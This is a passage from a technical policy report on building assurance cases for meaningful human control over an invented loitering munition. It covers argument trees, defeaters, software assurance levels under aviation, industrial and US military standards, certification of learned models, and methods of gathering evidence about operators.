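*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes a similar division and is probably the closest thing to a ready-made template for control. It separates people's rational control over a system from their physical control, and discusses their practical ability to stop the system or intervene effectively. However, its goal is to avoid unduly constraining the autonomy of people whom the system puts at risk. A family living next to the radar has neither kind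 of control over the munition, and a claim about the operator doesn't give them any.

The word "any" is also a problem, since the pass mark lets up to five of every 100 wrong attacks go ahead. Hiding that figure in a definition further down would mislead anyone who reads only the top line, so the figure should be part of the top claim. With that change, and more invented evidence, part of the tree looks like this:

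- **Top claim:** Within the operating envelope, operators can judge and prevent wrong attacks well enough to stop 95 of every 100 that have a listed reason to stop, while stopping no more than 10 of every 100 that have none.
  - *Context:* daylight, a camera view of the ground, a working link, one munition per operator, and operators who have passed the standard course.
  - *Argument:* the operator has to judge the attack, and the judgement has to take effect.
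  - *Side claim:* these two abilities, at the levels claimed below, are enough to meet the pass mark.
  - **Judgement claim:** Operators recognise listed reasons to stop, and press the button by second 10, often enough to meet the pass mark.
    - **Picture claim:** A current picture of the target and everything within 50 metres of it is on the screen by second 2. *(Not yet developed.)*
    - **Attention claim:** Operators examine the picture and decide correctly within 6 seconds. *(Not yet developed.)*
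  - **Action claim:** If the operator presses the button by second 10, the munition turns away by second 12.
    - *Context:* the limits on wind, dive angle and starting height that keep the last turning point at second 12 or later.
    - *Argument:* the command has to arrive, the software has to obey it, and the munition has to turn.
    - **Radio claim:** The command arrives within 1 second.
      - *Evidence:* radio trial report, with 400 commands sent over hills at up to the maximum range.
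      - *Side claim:* no place in the operating envelope has worse reception than the trial area.
      - *Assumption:* production radios perform like the trial radios.
    - **Turning claim:** The munition obeys the command and pulls out of its dive within 1 more second.
      - *Evidence:* software test records for every flight mode, and flight logs from 30 interrupted dives with inert warheads.
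      - *Side claim:* the trial munitions flew with the same software and the same weight as armed ones.

The action branch can be tied to evidence quickly because it concerns machinery. The judgement branch needs trials with people, so a case could easily contain far more evidence about radios than about operators.

The author should soon turn the assumption about production radios into a claim and support it with factory tests. SCSC holds that anything asserted without evidence should be self-evident to practitioners in the field, and it is not self-evident that a factory will build 2,000 radios as carefully as it built the first 20. SCSC also distinguishes a valid argument, whose claims would support the conclusion if they were all true, from a sound case. The fragment could be valid today, but it is not sound while the picture and attention claims have no evidence. SCSC calls such claims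 "aspirational" and warns against letting them become self-fulfilling prophecies, as might happen if the team designs a trial mainly to supply the missing evidence.

An author can also work upwards from existing evidence, as the GSN standard describes. An armed force that buys a finished munition may have little choice but to work this way, but it will then be tempted to choose claims that fit whatever tests the manufacturer happened to run.

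### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) summarises one system that sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test flight in which the munition did not respond to a stop command. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a slow clock at the test range. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound, such as a trial held only over flat ground when the claim also covers other terrain.

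The differences determine what engineers need to repair. If someone challenges the radio report when the problem is how the author used it, the team may repeat a good trial and get the same result, which won't fix the argument. GSN marks a challenge with a dashed arrow, which can point at a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them, and marks anything the challenge defeats with a cross.

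#### A jammed link

Jamming could block a stop command, which casts doubt on the radio claim. The envelope requires a working link, so a jammed attack is outside the case, but this exclusion doesn't protect the ambulance crew because jamming can begin during a dive.

A better answer is for the munition to break off any dive during which it loses the link. The operator's console routinely sends a time-stamped signal several times a second. If the newest signal is more than a second old, the munition breaks off, which takes another second. If the enemy jams the link at second 10, the munition therefore turns away by second 12, the same deadline that applies to the stop button. Jamming after second 10 doesn't affect control, because the operator could no longer have stopped the attack.

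An enemy might let the routine signals through and block only the stop command. The designers could therefore make the stop button end the routine signals, so that the munition reacts to a stop and to jamming in the same way. They would also need to prevent forged signals and keep the two clocks in agreement, which adds two claims that need evidence. If tests support both claims, the author can record the defeater as answered, but it applies again if a commander switches the rule off.

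#### A misleading display

Suppose display logs accurately record a fresh picture on the screen by second 2 in every trial. The picture could still show the wrong place, and that possibility undercuts the picture claim. If the munition's receiver can misplace a radar by up to 80 metres, a camera centred on the estimated position may show an empty yard while the ambulance stands just outside the frame.

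The designers could widen the view to 130 metres in every direction to cover the 80-metre error plus the 50 metres that the requirement protects. But every vehicle would then look smaller on the screen, and operators might miss the ambulance or need more than 6 seconds to find it. This is a new defeater, against the attention claim. It stays open, and the case stays unfinished, until operators repeat the recognition trial with the wider view.

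#### An operator who has stopped checking

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) observes that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement. The problem is worse with the invented munition because it attacks unless the operator intervenes, so the record is the same whether the operator studied the picture and found nothing wrong or was looking at a phone.

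A trial can easily miss lapses in operators' attention. Operators stay alert when half of the trial attacks include an ambulance, but in service they might see an ambulance in only one attack in 200. The console could insert practice pictures containing an ambulance between real attacks and record whether the operator notices it. This would give supervisors some warning of inattention, but it still would not show how operators behave after three months in the field. The assurance case should state this as an unresolved doubt.

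*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes what to write down about each defeater, including the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how severe its effect could be. A record for the inattentive operator might read:

An assurance case might record a doubt that operators will keep examining pictures carefully after many attacks that they had no reason to stop. In the trial, operators had a reason to stop one attack in two, but in service it may be one in 200. If they stop examining the pictures, the munition could strike with an ambulance in view while every component works. So far, the response has been to add practice pictures and change the operator every two hours. This relies on operators treating practice pictures as they treat real ones, and their performance after the first month of deployment is still unknown. A named officer therefore accepts the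 doubt for six months, then reviews it against the practice results.

In Assurance 2.0, a case can be complete with doubts left in it, provided that people have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. This is realistic, but it gives a lot of power to whoever makes the decision. A nuclear operator who accepts a doubt still has to satisfy a regulator, but a weapons programme could accept every inconvenient doubt and correctly report that it had considered them all. Each accepted doubt therefore needs an expiry date and the name of the person who accepted it, preferably someone with no stake in delivering the weapon on time.

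Authors can also pad the record with weak doubts that they know how to rebut. *Defeater Cards* calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, so it has little reason to raise weak ones. Bloomfield and colleagues looked for defeaters in their templates at two workshops with people from the defence ministry and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany. An author can also ask a language model for ideas, as *CoDefeater* (2024) did in two case studies with models much weaker than today's.

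### Borrowing from safety templates

Anyone writing a control case can borrow a good deal from published safety arguments. Two of the best known come from the University of York. The Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers a single machine-learning component, while *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. The Dstl templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a machine-learning sensor and later changes to the system.

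SACE's top-level division can be used to argue for control with almost no change. In one branch, the writer of the case argues that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context, and in another that it remains safe enough outside that context. The writer also has to show that the system recognises the boundary and crosses it safely. The munition can easily detect a lost link. Haze is harder, because someone has to decide how poor the picture can be before it counts as outside the context. The munition cannot detect that its operator has been awake for 20 hours, so the armed force has to limit operators' waking hours with a duty roster.

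SACE also has a useful way of describing a hazardous scenario, by combining what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. For control, an author could write "The munition is circling, an ambulance has stopped beside a permitted radar, and the software starts a dive", which is much easier to test than "loss of control".

AMLAS applies if the designers add a trained detector that outlines vehicles in the operator's picture. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the component's requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply it to a road-sign detector and note that AMLAS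 has supported policy and industry guidance for defence. They mainly address traditional machine learning such as image classifiers, so a large language model that summarised the scene for the operator would need other methods.

All this work could still leave the control claim unsupported. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume that the component's safety requirements are correct, which the case for the whole system must show. An excellent AMLAS case might prove that the detector outlines 99 of every 100 ambulances even if the operator has no time to look at the outline. Hawkins and colleagues do tell engineers to consider automation bias in the people who oversee a component, but only as an influence on the component's requirements.

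The two kinds of case differ mainly in the operator's role. In a safety case, the operator is one safeguard among several, and engineers can rely less on one safeguard when another improves. If the detector became good enough, a safety argument might do without the operator. In a control case, the author has to prove that the operator can judge and stop an attack, so a better detector can help the operator but can't replace them. The Dstl templates' safety monitor has the same limitation. It has guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and similar guards could enforce the commander's search area and time limit. A guard that cancels an attack automatically may save lives, but the cancellation doesn't show whether the operator could have stopped the attack.

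The reverse can happen too. A weapon could pass its control case and be dangerous because its operators judge badly.

Other parts need rewriting or are missing. Unlike a pedestrian in front of a car, a radar crew will try to fool the munition's detector, so an author can't rely on past frequency alone to estimate how often a hazard will occur. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input and leaves legal and ethical questions to separate guidance, but deciding what counts as sufficient control is one of the hardest parts of a control case. SACE also doesn't address the extra problems of several systems working together, which would matter if munitions began to share targets.

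Bloomfield and colleagues intended their templates to help people think through their own assurance cases, and assumed that those people would work under British regulations and legislation, including some defence requirements. Without a regulator to send back a case that hasn't been fully thought through, an armed force could fill in the templates, replace "safe" with "under control" and produce a case that looks finished.

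### One case or three

The munition needs arguments about safety, law and control. Because these arguments affect each other, a single case would help by keeping them consistent. For instance, when the operator stops an attack, the stop supports the control argument but creates a safety hazard, because the munition turns away with a live warhead and has to come down somewhere. If the safety engineers respond by making the munition explode in the air after every stop, the legal argument will have to address possible harm to whatever is underneath.

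Dividing the argument into three linked cases, for safety, legality and human control, lets each group of reviewers reject its own part. A single case would be huge, and few people could judge all of it, because explosives engineers, lawyers and specialists in human performance use different evidence. For example, a weapons trial cannot measure a legal conclusion. In a single case, a long record of safe storage might also make a weak control argument look better than it is.

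When different teams write separate assurance cases, each may assume that another has dealt with a risk. The legal reviewers may assume that an operator can cancel an attack when an ambulance appears, while the control engineers assume that the lawyers have excluded places where ambulances are likely. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a way to connect cases. Each case states what it guarantees and which assumptions the guarantee depends on. Engineers then check that another case meets those assumptions, and if none does, they restrict how people may use the system. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers, which only works if body heat shows through the workers' clothes. If nothing else in the system can ensure this, the employer has to restrict what workers wear.

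For the munition, the control case might guarantee that operators meet the pass mark in daylight with one munition each. Legal reviewers could then rely on that guarantee, but not for a night attack. Three linked cases seem better than a single huge one, provided they share one definition of the operating envelope and one person is responsible for the links. If the armed force can't meet both conditions, it should accept the single case.

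The author also has to decide how to divide the control argument itself. Each option requires a different side claim and tends to miss different things:

| Divide by | What the reviewer has to believe | What the author may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, such as jamming or a misleading picture | The list of hazards is complete | An enemy trick that nobody thought of |
| Requirement, such as the 95-in-100 pass mark | The requirements together amount to control | A mistake in a requirement that the weapon meets perfectly |
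| Phase, such as planning, search, dive and the time after a stop | The phases cover the mission, and the author has dealt with effects that carry over | An early mistake that does its damage later |

Dividing the argument by requirement makes it easiest to audit and fits a contract well, since the buyer can tick off each item. It is also the division most likely to repeat the airliner's spoiler problem, producing a weapon that exactly meets a bad specification. Dividing by hazard makes people think about failure from the start, but in a long list they can miss that six hazards all use up the same 2 spare seconds.

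An argument tree about control is best divided first by phase, because the people in charge and the information they have change from one phase to the next. Within each phase, the author can take the hazards one by one and use the numerical requirements to show that the team has dealt with each. The tree also needs a claim, separate from any single phase, that the operator correctly understands which attack the commander authorised. If the commander excluded the road beside the radar and that exclusion never reached the operator's screen, both of them could do their jobs properly and the munition would still strike the road.

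## Deciding how much rigour each software function needs

The turning claim in the munition's argument tree depends partly on software test records. A reviewer has to decide how many tests, and which other checks, are enough. Checking everything as thoroughly as possible would cost too much, and some software, such as the code that prints a maintenance log, doesn't need line-by-line inspection. Engineers therefore give each function a software assurance level, which sets how much development and checking its software needs based on what a failure could cause.

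### Levels in airliners and factories

DO-178C, the aviation guideline, has five levels. Engineers work out how badly a failure could affect the aircraft and the people aboard, and the answer sets the level. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code does what its requirements ask. For some objectives, a person other than the author has to do the check. In the 2011 edition the numbers are:

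| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its checks need a second person. The amount of work drops most between levels C and D.

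IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, starts from how much a protective function has to reduce a risk. Suppose that a chemical tank would overflow and kill someone once in 10 years, and its owner will tolerate this once in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off has to make the accident 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it. That puts it at safety integrity level 2 in the standard's 2010 edition:

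| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures, if needed often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

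"Rarely" means no more than once a year. The level then determines which development and checking methods the engineers should use, with some freedom to combine them.

### The American military procedure

Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate most hazards by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, they combine severity with a category for how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, because the probability that one software function fails is "difficult at best" to determine. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this use of control categories as unique to the standard.

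The first step is to rate how severe an accident could be. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, significant irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cause significant but reversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $1 million. A marginal accident could injure someone badly enough to miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one could cause only a lesser injury.

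The engineers then choose one of five control categories. The examples here are invented.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect a fault and intervene before the harm | A munition without a radio link starts its own dive |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | A gun turns by itself, and a separate sensor can cut its power |
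| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that something or someone else has to complete, with independent backups for every defined hazard | Software proposes a launch, a person has to turn a key, and separate interlocks guard against a false launch |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident | A screen shows when parts are due for replacement |
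| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | A program records training hours |

Severity and control category together give a software criticality index, from 1 for the most work to 5 for none:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
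| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work, and the standard also covers what happens if the programme doesn't do it:

| Index | Minimum work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests | High |
| 2 | The same without the code analysis | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests | Medium |
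| 4 | Run safety tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

A programme can therefore skip the work for index 1 without breaking the rules, but the programme manager must record a High risk, then either pay for the missing work or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk. A representative of the weapon's users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but the procedure has no equivalent representative for people who live near the target.

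A safety standard doesn't obviously apply to an attack. Under the 2012 definitions, a mishap causes "unintentional" death, injury or damage. The death of the radar's crew is intended, so it is not a mishap, but the death of an ambulance crew beside the radar probably is. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged proportionate are harder to classify.

The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to cover civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, which include a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to identify requirements for reducing it. It lists no changes to the severity table, the control categories or the matrix. The action plan behind the amendment called for safety reviews to consider features such as "pre-planned post-launch abort", which is close to a stop function.

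### Four functions of the munition

Four of the loitering munition's functions matter most for control. A fault in any of them could kill an unintended person, so the severity is catastrophic for all four.

| Function | Possible fault | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Takes an airport's radar for a military one | 2, because the operator has time to stop the attack | 1 |
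| Area limit | Allows an attack outside the search area | 2, for the same reason | 1 |
| Operator display | Shows the wrong place, or a picture that is too old | 2, because the operator must act on the picture at once | 1 |
| Stop function | Ignores the stop command | 1, because nothing else can stop the dive in time | 1 |

The entry for the display depends on whether the operator has enough time to respond. In the 2012 text, category 2 assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for the response, which is almost certainly the wrong way round; presumably the time required should not exceed the time available. The munition's operator has 12 seconds and the whole response takes 10, so category 2 fits on that reading.

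All four functions get index 1, so the scheme doesn't help an engineer decide which to check first. This is because it grades by severity and the product is a warhead. A designer can still move a function out of index 1 by adding a safeguard. For example, a separate device with its own satellite receiver could keep the warhead unarmed outside the search area. The area-limit software then couldn't do harm unless the second device also allowed arming. If the other defined hazards had backups too, the designers could argue for category 3 and index 2.

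The industrial scheme gives a very different answer for the stop function. If operators press the button in time in 96 of every 100 attacks that they should stop, the machinery has to work 99 times in 100 to meet the pass mark of 95, because 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95. One failure in 100 demands is at the strict end of level 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508. This level is low because the armed force has promised to stop only 95 in 100 of these attacks, whereas the military index is high because someone could die. Readers told only that the stop function is "level 1" could therefore think it excellent or barely adequate, depending on which standard they had in mind.

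DO-178C's software levels cannot be applied directly to the munition because they depend on the harm a failure could cause to an aircraft and its occupants. The munition has no occupants and is designed to destroy itself.

### Credit for an operator who can intervene

Category 2 already takes account of the operator, but at catastrophic severity this doesn't reduce the rigour required, since categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1. A programme short of money could go further and argue that a person oversees every attack, so the target recognition software doesn't really decide anything. It could then put that software in category 3, which changes the index to 2 and removes the code analysis. If it described the software as only advising the operator, category 4 would change the index to 3 and remove the design analysis too.

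Both arguments misread the standard. Category 3 requires someone or something other than the software to complete the command, but the munition dives if the operator does nothing, so having a veto doesn't count as completing the command. An official who has heard "a human controls every attack" for three years might still accept category 3 without checking this, particularly as the standard's list of definitions doesn't include "control entity", its term for whoever or whatever completes the command.

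The reasoning is then circular. The programme checks the software less because it assumes that the operator will catch mistakes, but less-checked software gives the operator more mistakes to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that thoroughly checked software picks a wrong target in 1 of every 100 attacks and the operator stops 95 percent of those. The munition then hits a wrong target in 5 of every 10,000 attacks. If less-checked software picks a wrong target four times as often, the figure rises to 20. If operators in the field stop only half of the wrong attacks, it rises to 200. The false claim about operators adds to this figure in two ways, because operators stop fewer wrong attacks than the programme assumed and the software, which was checked less because of that assumption, makes more of them.

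A lower severity makes the problem easier to miss. Suppose the munition had a small charge that could injure people but would be very unlikely to kill them. The worst accident would then be critical, and moving the software from category 1 to category 2 would change its index from 1 to 2, which requires less rigour. Category 2 is fair when each operator has one munition. If a commander gives each operator three, the operator may look at the third only after its last turning point, as in the earlier example. That munition's software then belongs in category 1 and needs a code analysis that nobody did. The commander's staffing decision has raised the rigour the software needed, perhaps years after engineers finished it.

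Civil schemes have the same weakness. In industry, an engineer who assumes that an operator will catch nine failures in ten can accept a protective device that fails ten times as often, a difference of one safety integrity level. In aviation, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's automatic trim system as "major" in normal flight, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it quickly. Its simulator tests didn't include the faulty sensor or the simultaneous alerts that crews later faced. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

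An armed force can avoid this circular reasoning by setting levels of rigour as if nobody could intervene. It would lower a level only after trials showed that ordinary operators intervene in time, and raise it again if the trials' conditions no longer held. It should also check the display and the stop function at least as strictly as any software whose level it lowered because of them. In the assurance case, "target recognition belongs in category 2" should be a separate claim, visibly linked to the claim about the operator, so that a reviewer who rejects one will question the other.

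Engineers may fairly object that, for the small-charge version, the cautious rule ignores a real safeguard and moves money from training operators to inspecting code. For the lethal version, the matrix requires the same work in categories 1 and 2, so the rule adds no work unless the programme was hoping for category 3.

### What a level certifies

If an assessor agrees that software meets level A of DO-178C, the developers have shown that they achieved 71 objectives. The assessor has not measured how often the software fails, and DO-178C states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate. The FAA expects catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and people sometimes wrongly attach that number to level A software.

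The mistake is easier to make with IEC 61508 because its levels do come with failure rates. As Adler and Klaes explain, these rates cover random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. The standard treats every software fault as systematic, meaning the same input in the same state produces the same failure each time. It has no measure of how well its recommended software methods prevent such faults. A level 3 shut-off may therefore have good figures for its relays, while the only evidence for its software is a list of completed activities.

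The Department of Defense more cautiously describes the work as increasing confidence. American safety engineers also calculate how combinations of faults could lead to an accident. According to slides from the NDIA, a defence-industry association, the Pentagon's software safety handbook instructs them to treat a software error as certain (a probability of 1) unless they have analysis to justify a lower figure.

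So the rating "index 1, all work complete" belongs in the munition's argument as evidence about how engineers built the software. It supports the turning claim because it shows that they looked hard for faults and removed those they found. The claim that the munition pulls out within 1 second in 99 of 100 dives needs measurements of dives. Showing that a failure is very rare would take more dives than anyone could run. A level of rigour also doesn't correct a bad requirement, such as the one for the airliner's spoilers.

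### Why code coverage fails for learned models

One of the main checks in DO-178C measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the munition's software has a rule to dive if the signal matches the list, the radar is inside the search area and no stop command has arrived.

At level C, the tests have to run every statement. One test does that for this rule, with a match inside the area and no stop command. At level B, the tests also have to produce both outcomes, so the testers add a signal that doesn't match. At level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests:

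| Signal matches | Inside the area | Stop command | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Dive |
| No | Yes | No | No dive |
| Yes | No | No | No dive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No dive |

Suppose a programmer has connected the stop condition to a memory location that never changes. The munition passes the first two tests, but the last test exposes the fault because the munition dives despite the stop command. Testers at lower levels would also try the stop command if they were working from a good list of requirements, but at level A the tests would not satisfy the coverage rule if testers forgot it.

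Suppose the designers replace the stored list of radars with a small learned model. It scores each signal's frequency and pulse length separately, from 0 to 1, by how closely each matches that of a military radar. It multiplies the frequency score by 0.6 and the pulse score by 0.8, and reports a target if the total is above 1. A military radar with two perfect scores gets 1.4. A weather radar with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78, so the munition does not attack it.

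If training had produced 0.9 instead of 0.6, the weather radar would get 0.81 + 0.24 = 1.05 and the munition would attack it. Yet a single test with the military radar runs every multiplication in both versions and gives the right answer in both. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a real neural network exercises all the artificial neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100 percent coverage. For the same reason, there is little to examine in code analysis, the extra work for index 1 in the military scheme. An inspector can read all the multiplications without learning which radars the munition will attack, because that depends on the numbers from training.

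*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, adds that no practical dataset covers every event in a real environment. European aviation regulators ask for a different kind of evidence, which they call learning assurance. Developers must show that their data suit the conditions of use, test the model on data kept out of training, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new inputs. They must also record how they produced each version of the model.

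This suits learned models much better than coverage, but it assumes that future inputs will resemble the data. Adler and Klaes put typical misclassification rates in 2022 between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Better models have appeared since, but a low error rate on last year's recordings wouldn't justify claiming the same rate against an enemy who is trying to cause errors.

### Guidance for learned software in 2026

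Aviation still has no finished standard for software of this kind. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have been working on one together since 2019, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

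The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after delivery. Developers couldn't use it for anything above level C. It also left out human factors and information security, although EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on both. For a weapon, those two omissions matter at least as much as the level C limit, because a claim that people control the munition is largely about human factors, and an enemy will attack the radio link and the software.

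The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) at first accepted only applications that kept machine learning out of software at levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. An applicant can't claim a lower level for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to the different areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human user may be absent. The comment period closed in August.

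In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A reviewer could ask the munition's designers the same question before letting them choose a control category.

The FAA has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who can ignore the recommendation. The FAA and Collins chose a level D function for this first trial and agreed on how the company could show compliance. The FAA's initial approvals will cover only models that do not change after delivery.

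American military guidance is older. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists MIL-STD-882E with its 2023 amendment as the current version, and an instruction from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still relied on it in May. A speaker at an NDIA conference in 2023 said that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if officials approved a revision. The Department of Defense (2023) has separate safety precepts for unmanned systems, which include a section on safe machine learning.

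Aviation and military rules differ most when engineers don't yet know how to do the required work. The draft aviation standard would rule out a learned model for target recognition, since the function would sit well above level C. Under MIL-STD-882E, the programme would record a High risk because it couldn't complete a meaningful code analysis, and an official could accept that risk. This may sometimes be right in a war, but it lets the programme proceed without knowing how to do the analysis, whereas an aviation manufacturer would have to wait until someone found a better method.

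### Giving control its own levels

An obvious remedy for the circularity is to create levels of control assurance that parallel the software levels. A stronger claim about the operator would then require stronger evidence, just as level A software requires more checks than level D software.

Such levels differ from scales that describe how people and machines share the work. Fisher and colleagues use a scale of autonomy on which, at "partial autonomy", an operator has to monitor the system and be ready to intervene immediately. EASA has four levels of AI, from automated information gathering to advanced automation with little or no human intervention, and the Coons-Reed bill in the United States has two levels of human judgment. These scales can describe what a person is supposed to do, but the munition's level on any of them would stay the same if its operator failed to do it.

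A level of control assurance would instead grade the evidence. A simple version might look like this:

| Control level | Where the armed force may use the weapon | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where civilians are very unlikely, such as open sea | Tests of the limits set before launch and of any stop function |
| 2 | Where civilians may arrive during the attack | Level 1, plus trials in which ordinary operators meet the pass mark |
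| 3 | Where civilians are normally present | Level 2, plus trials that outsiders design, with tired operators and an enemy team that jams and deceives |

The levels depend on who could be nearby because classifying by severity alone would put almost every weapon in the top class, as happened with the four functions. The levels would also let an armed force spend less on a weapon for use at sea than on one for use in a town, and write the difference into a contract before the manufacturer starts work.

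A table like this one would look more authoritative than it deserved. DO-178C grew out of decades of experience with aircraft software, and nobody has comparable experience of which trials predict an operator's behaviour in war. Salespeople would soon advertise a "control level 3 munition", although the level describes trials of a weapon with certain operators in certain conditions. Unlike the properties of software, which stay the same when a force ships it to another country, an operator's performance can change overnight with a new shift pattern. An armed force that assigns its own levels could also classify a village as a place where civilians are very unlikely to be present.

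Levels for control seem worth having if they set a minimum and never replace the argument. They would be most useful for limiting how much credit engineers can take for the operator when they categorise the software. At level 1 they could take none, so they would put the weapon's recognition software in category 1. At levels 2 and 3, they could use category 2, but only inside the operating envelope of the trials. They could not use category 3 for any weapon that attacks by default unless somebody stops it. If a commander then gave one operator three munitions, the control level would lapse until new trials supported it, and the credit would end the same day.

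## Collecting evidence that people can exercise control

The argument tree for the hypothetical munition still has no evidence that a current picture is on the operator's screen by second 2, or that operators examine it and decide correctly within 6 seconds. The claims about the radio and turning have some evidence, though perhaps too little. An armed force can look for more evidence in formal proofs, simulations, live trials, experiments with operators and records from use, but the cheapest of these provide the least information about people.

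In 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would want to see for autonomous inspection robots. They asked for simulation as well as physical tests, and for evidence that operators can intervene when needed (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*). A weapon needs the same kinds of evidence, and some of it has to come from testers who are trying to defeat the weapon.

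### Proof and simulation

Suppose the munition's decision to dive depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the radar is inside the search area and whether a stop command has arrived. These conditions can combine in just over a million ways (2 to the power of 20). Testers might try a few hundred combinations, but a computer can check them all, or prove from the program's logic that no dive starts or continues after a valid stop command. One robot discussed at the British workshop inspects a room containing radioactive material. Its developers use formal methods to verify a separate safety agent that steps in if the robot breaks a safety rule.

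A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Mistakes matter less today because computers can check each step, and engineers have verified substantial programs this way, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. But the description can still be wrong. For example, the munition's designers might assume that every stop command arrives intact and that the fins always respond. Their proof would be good evidence for part of the turning claim, but it would provide no evidence about whether the operator saw the ambulance.

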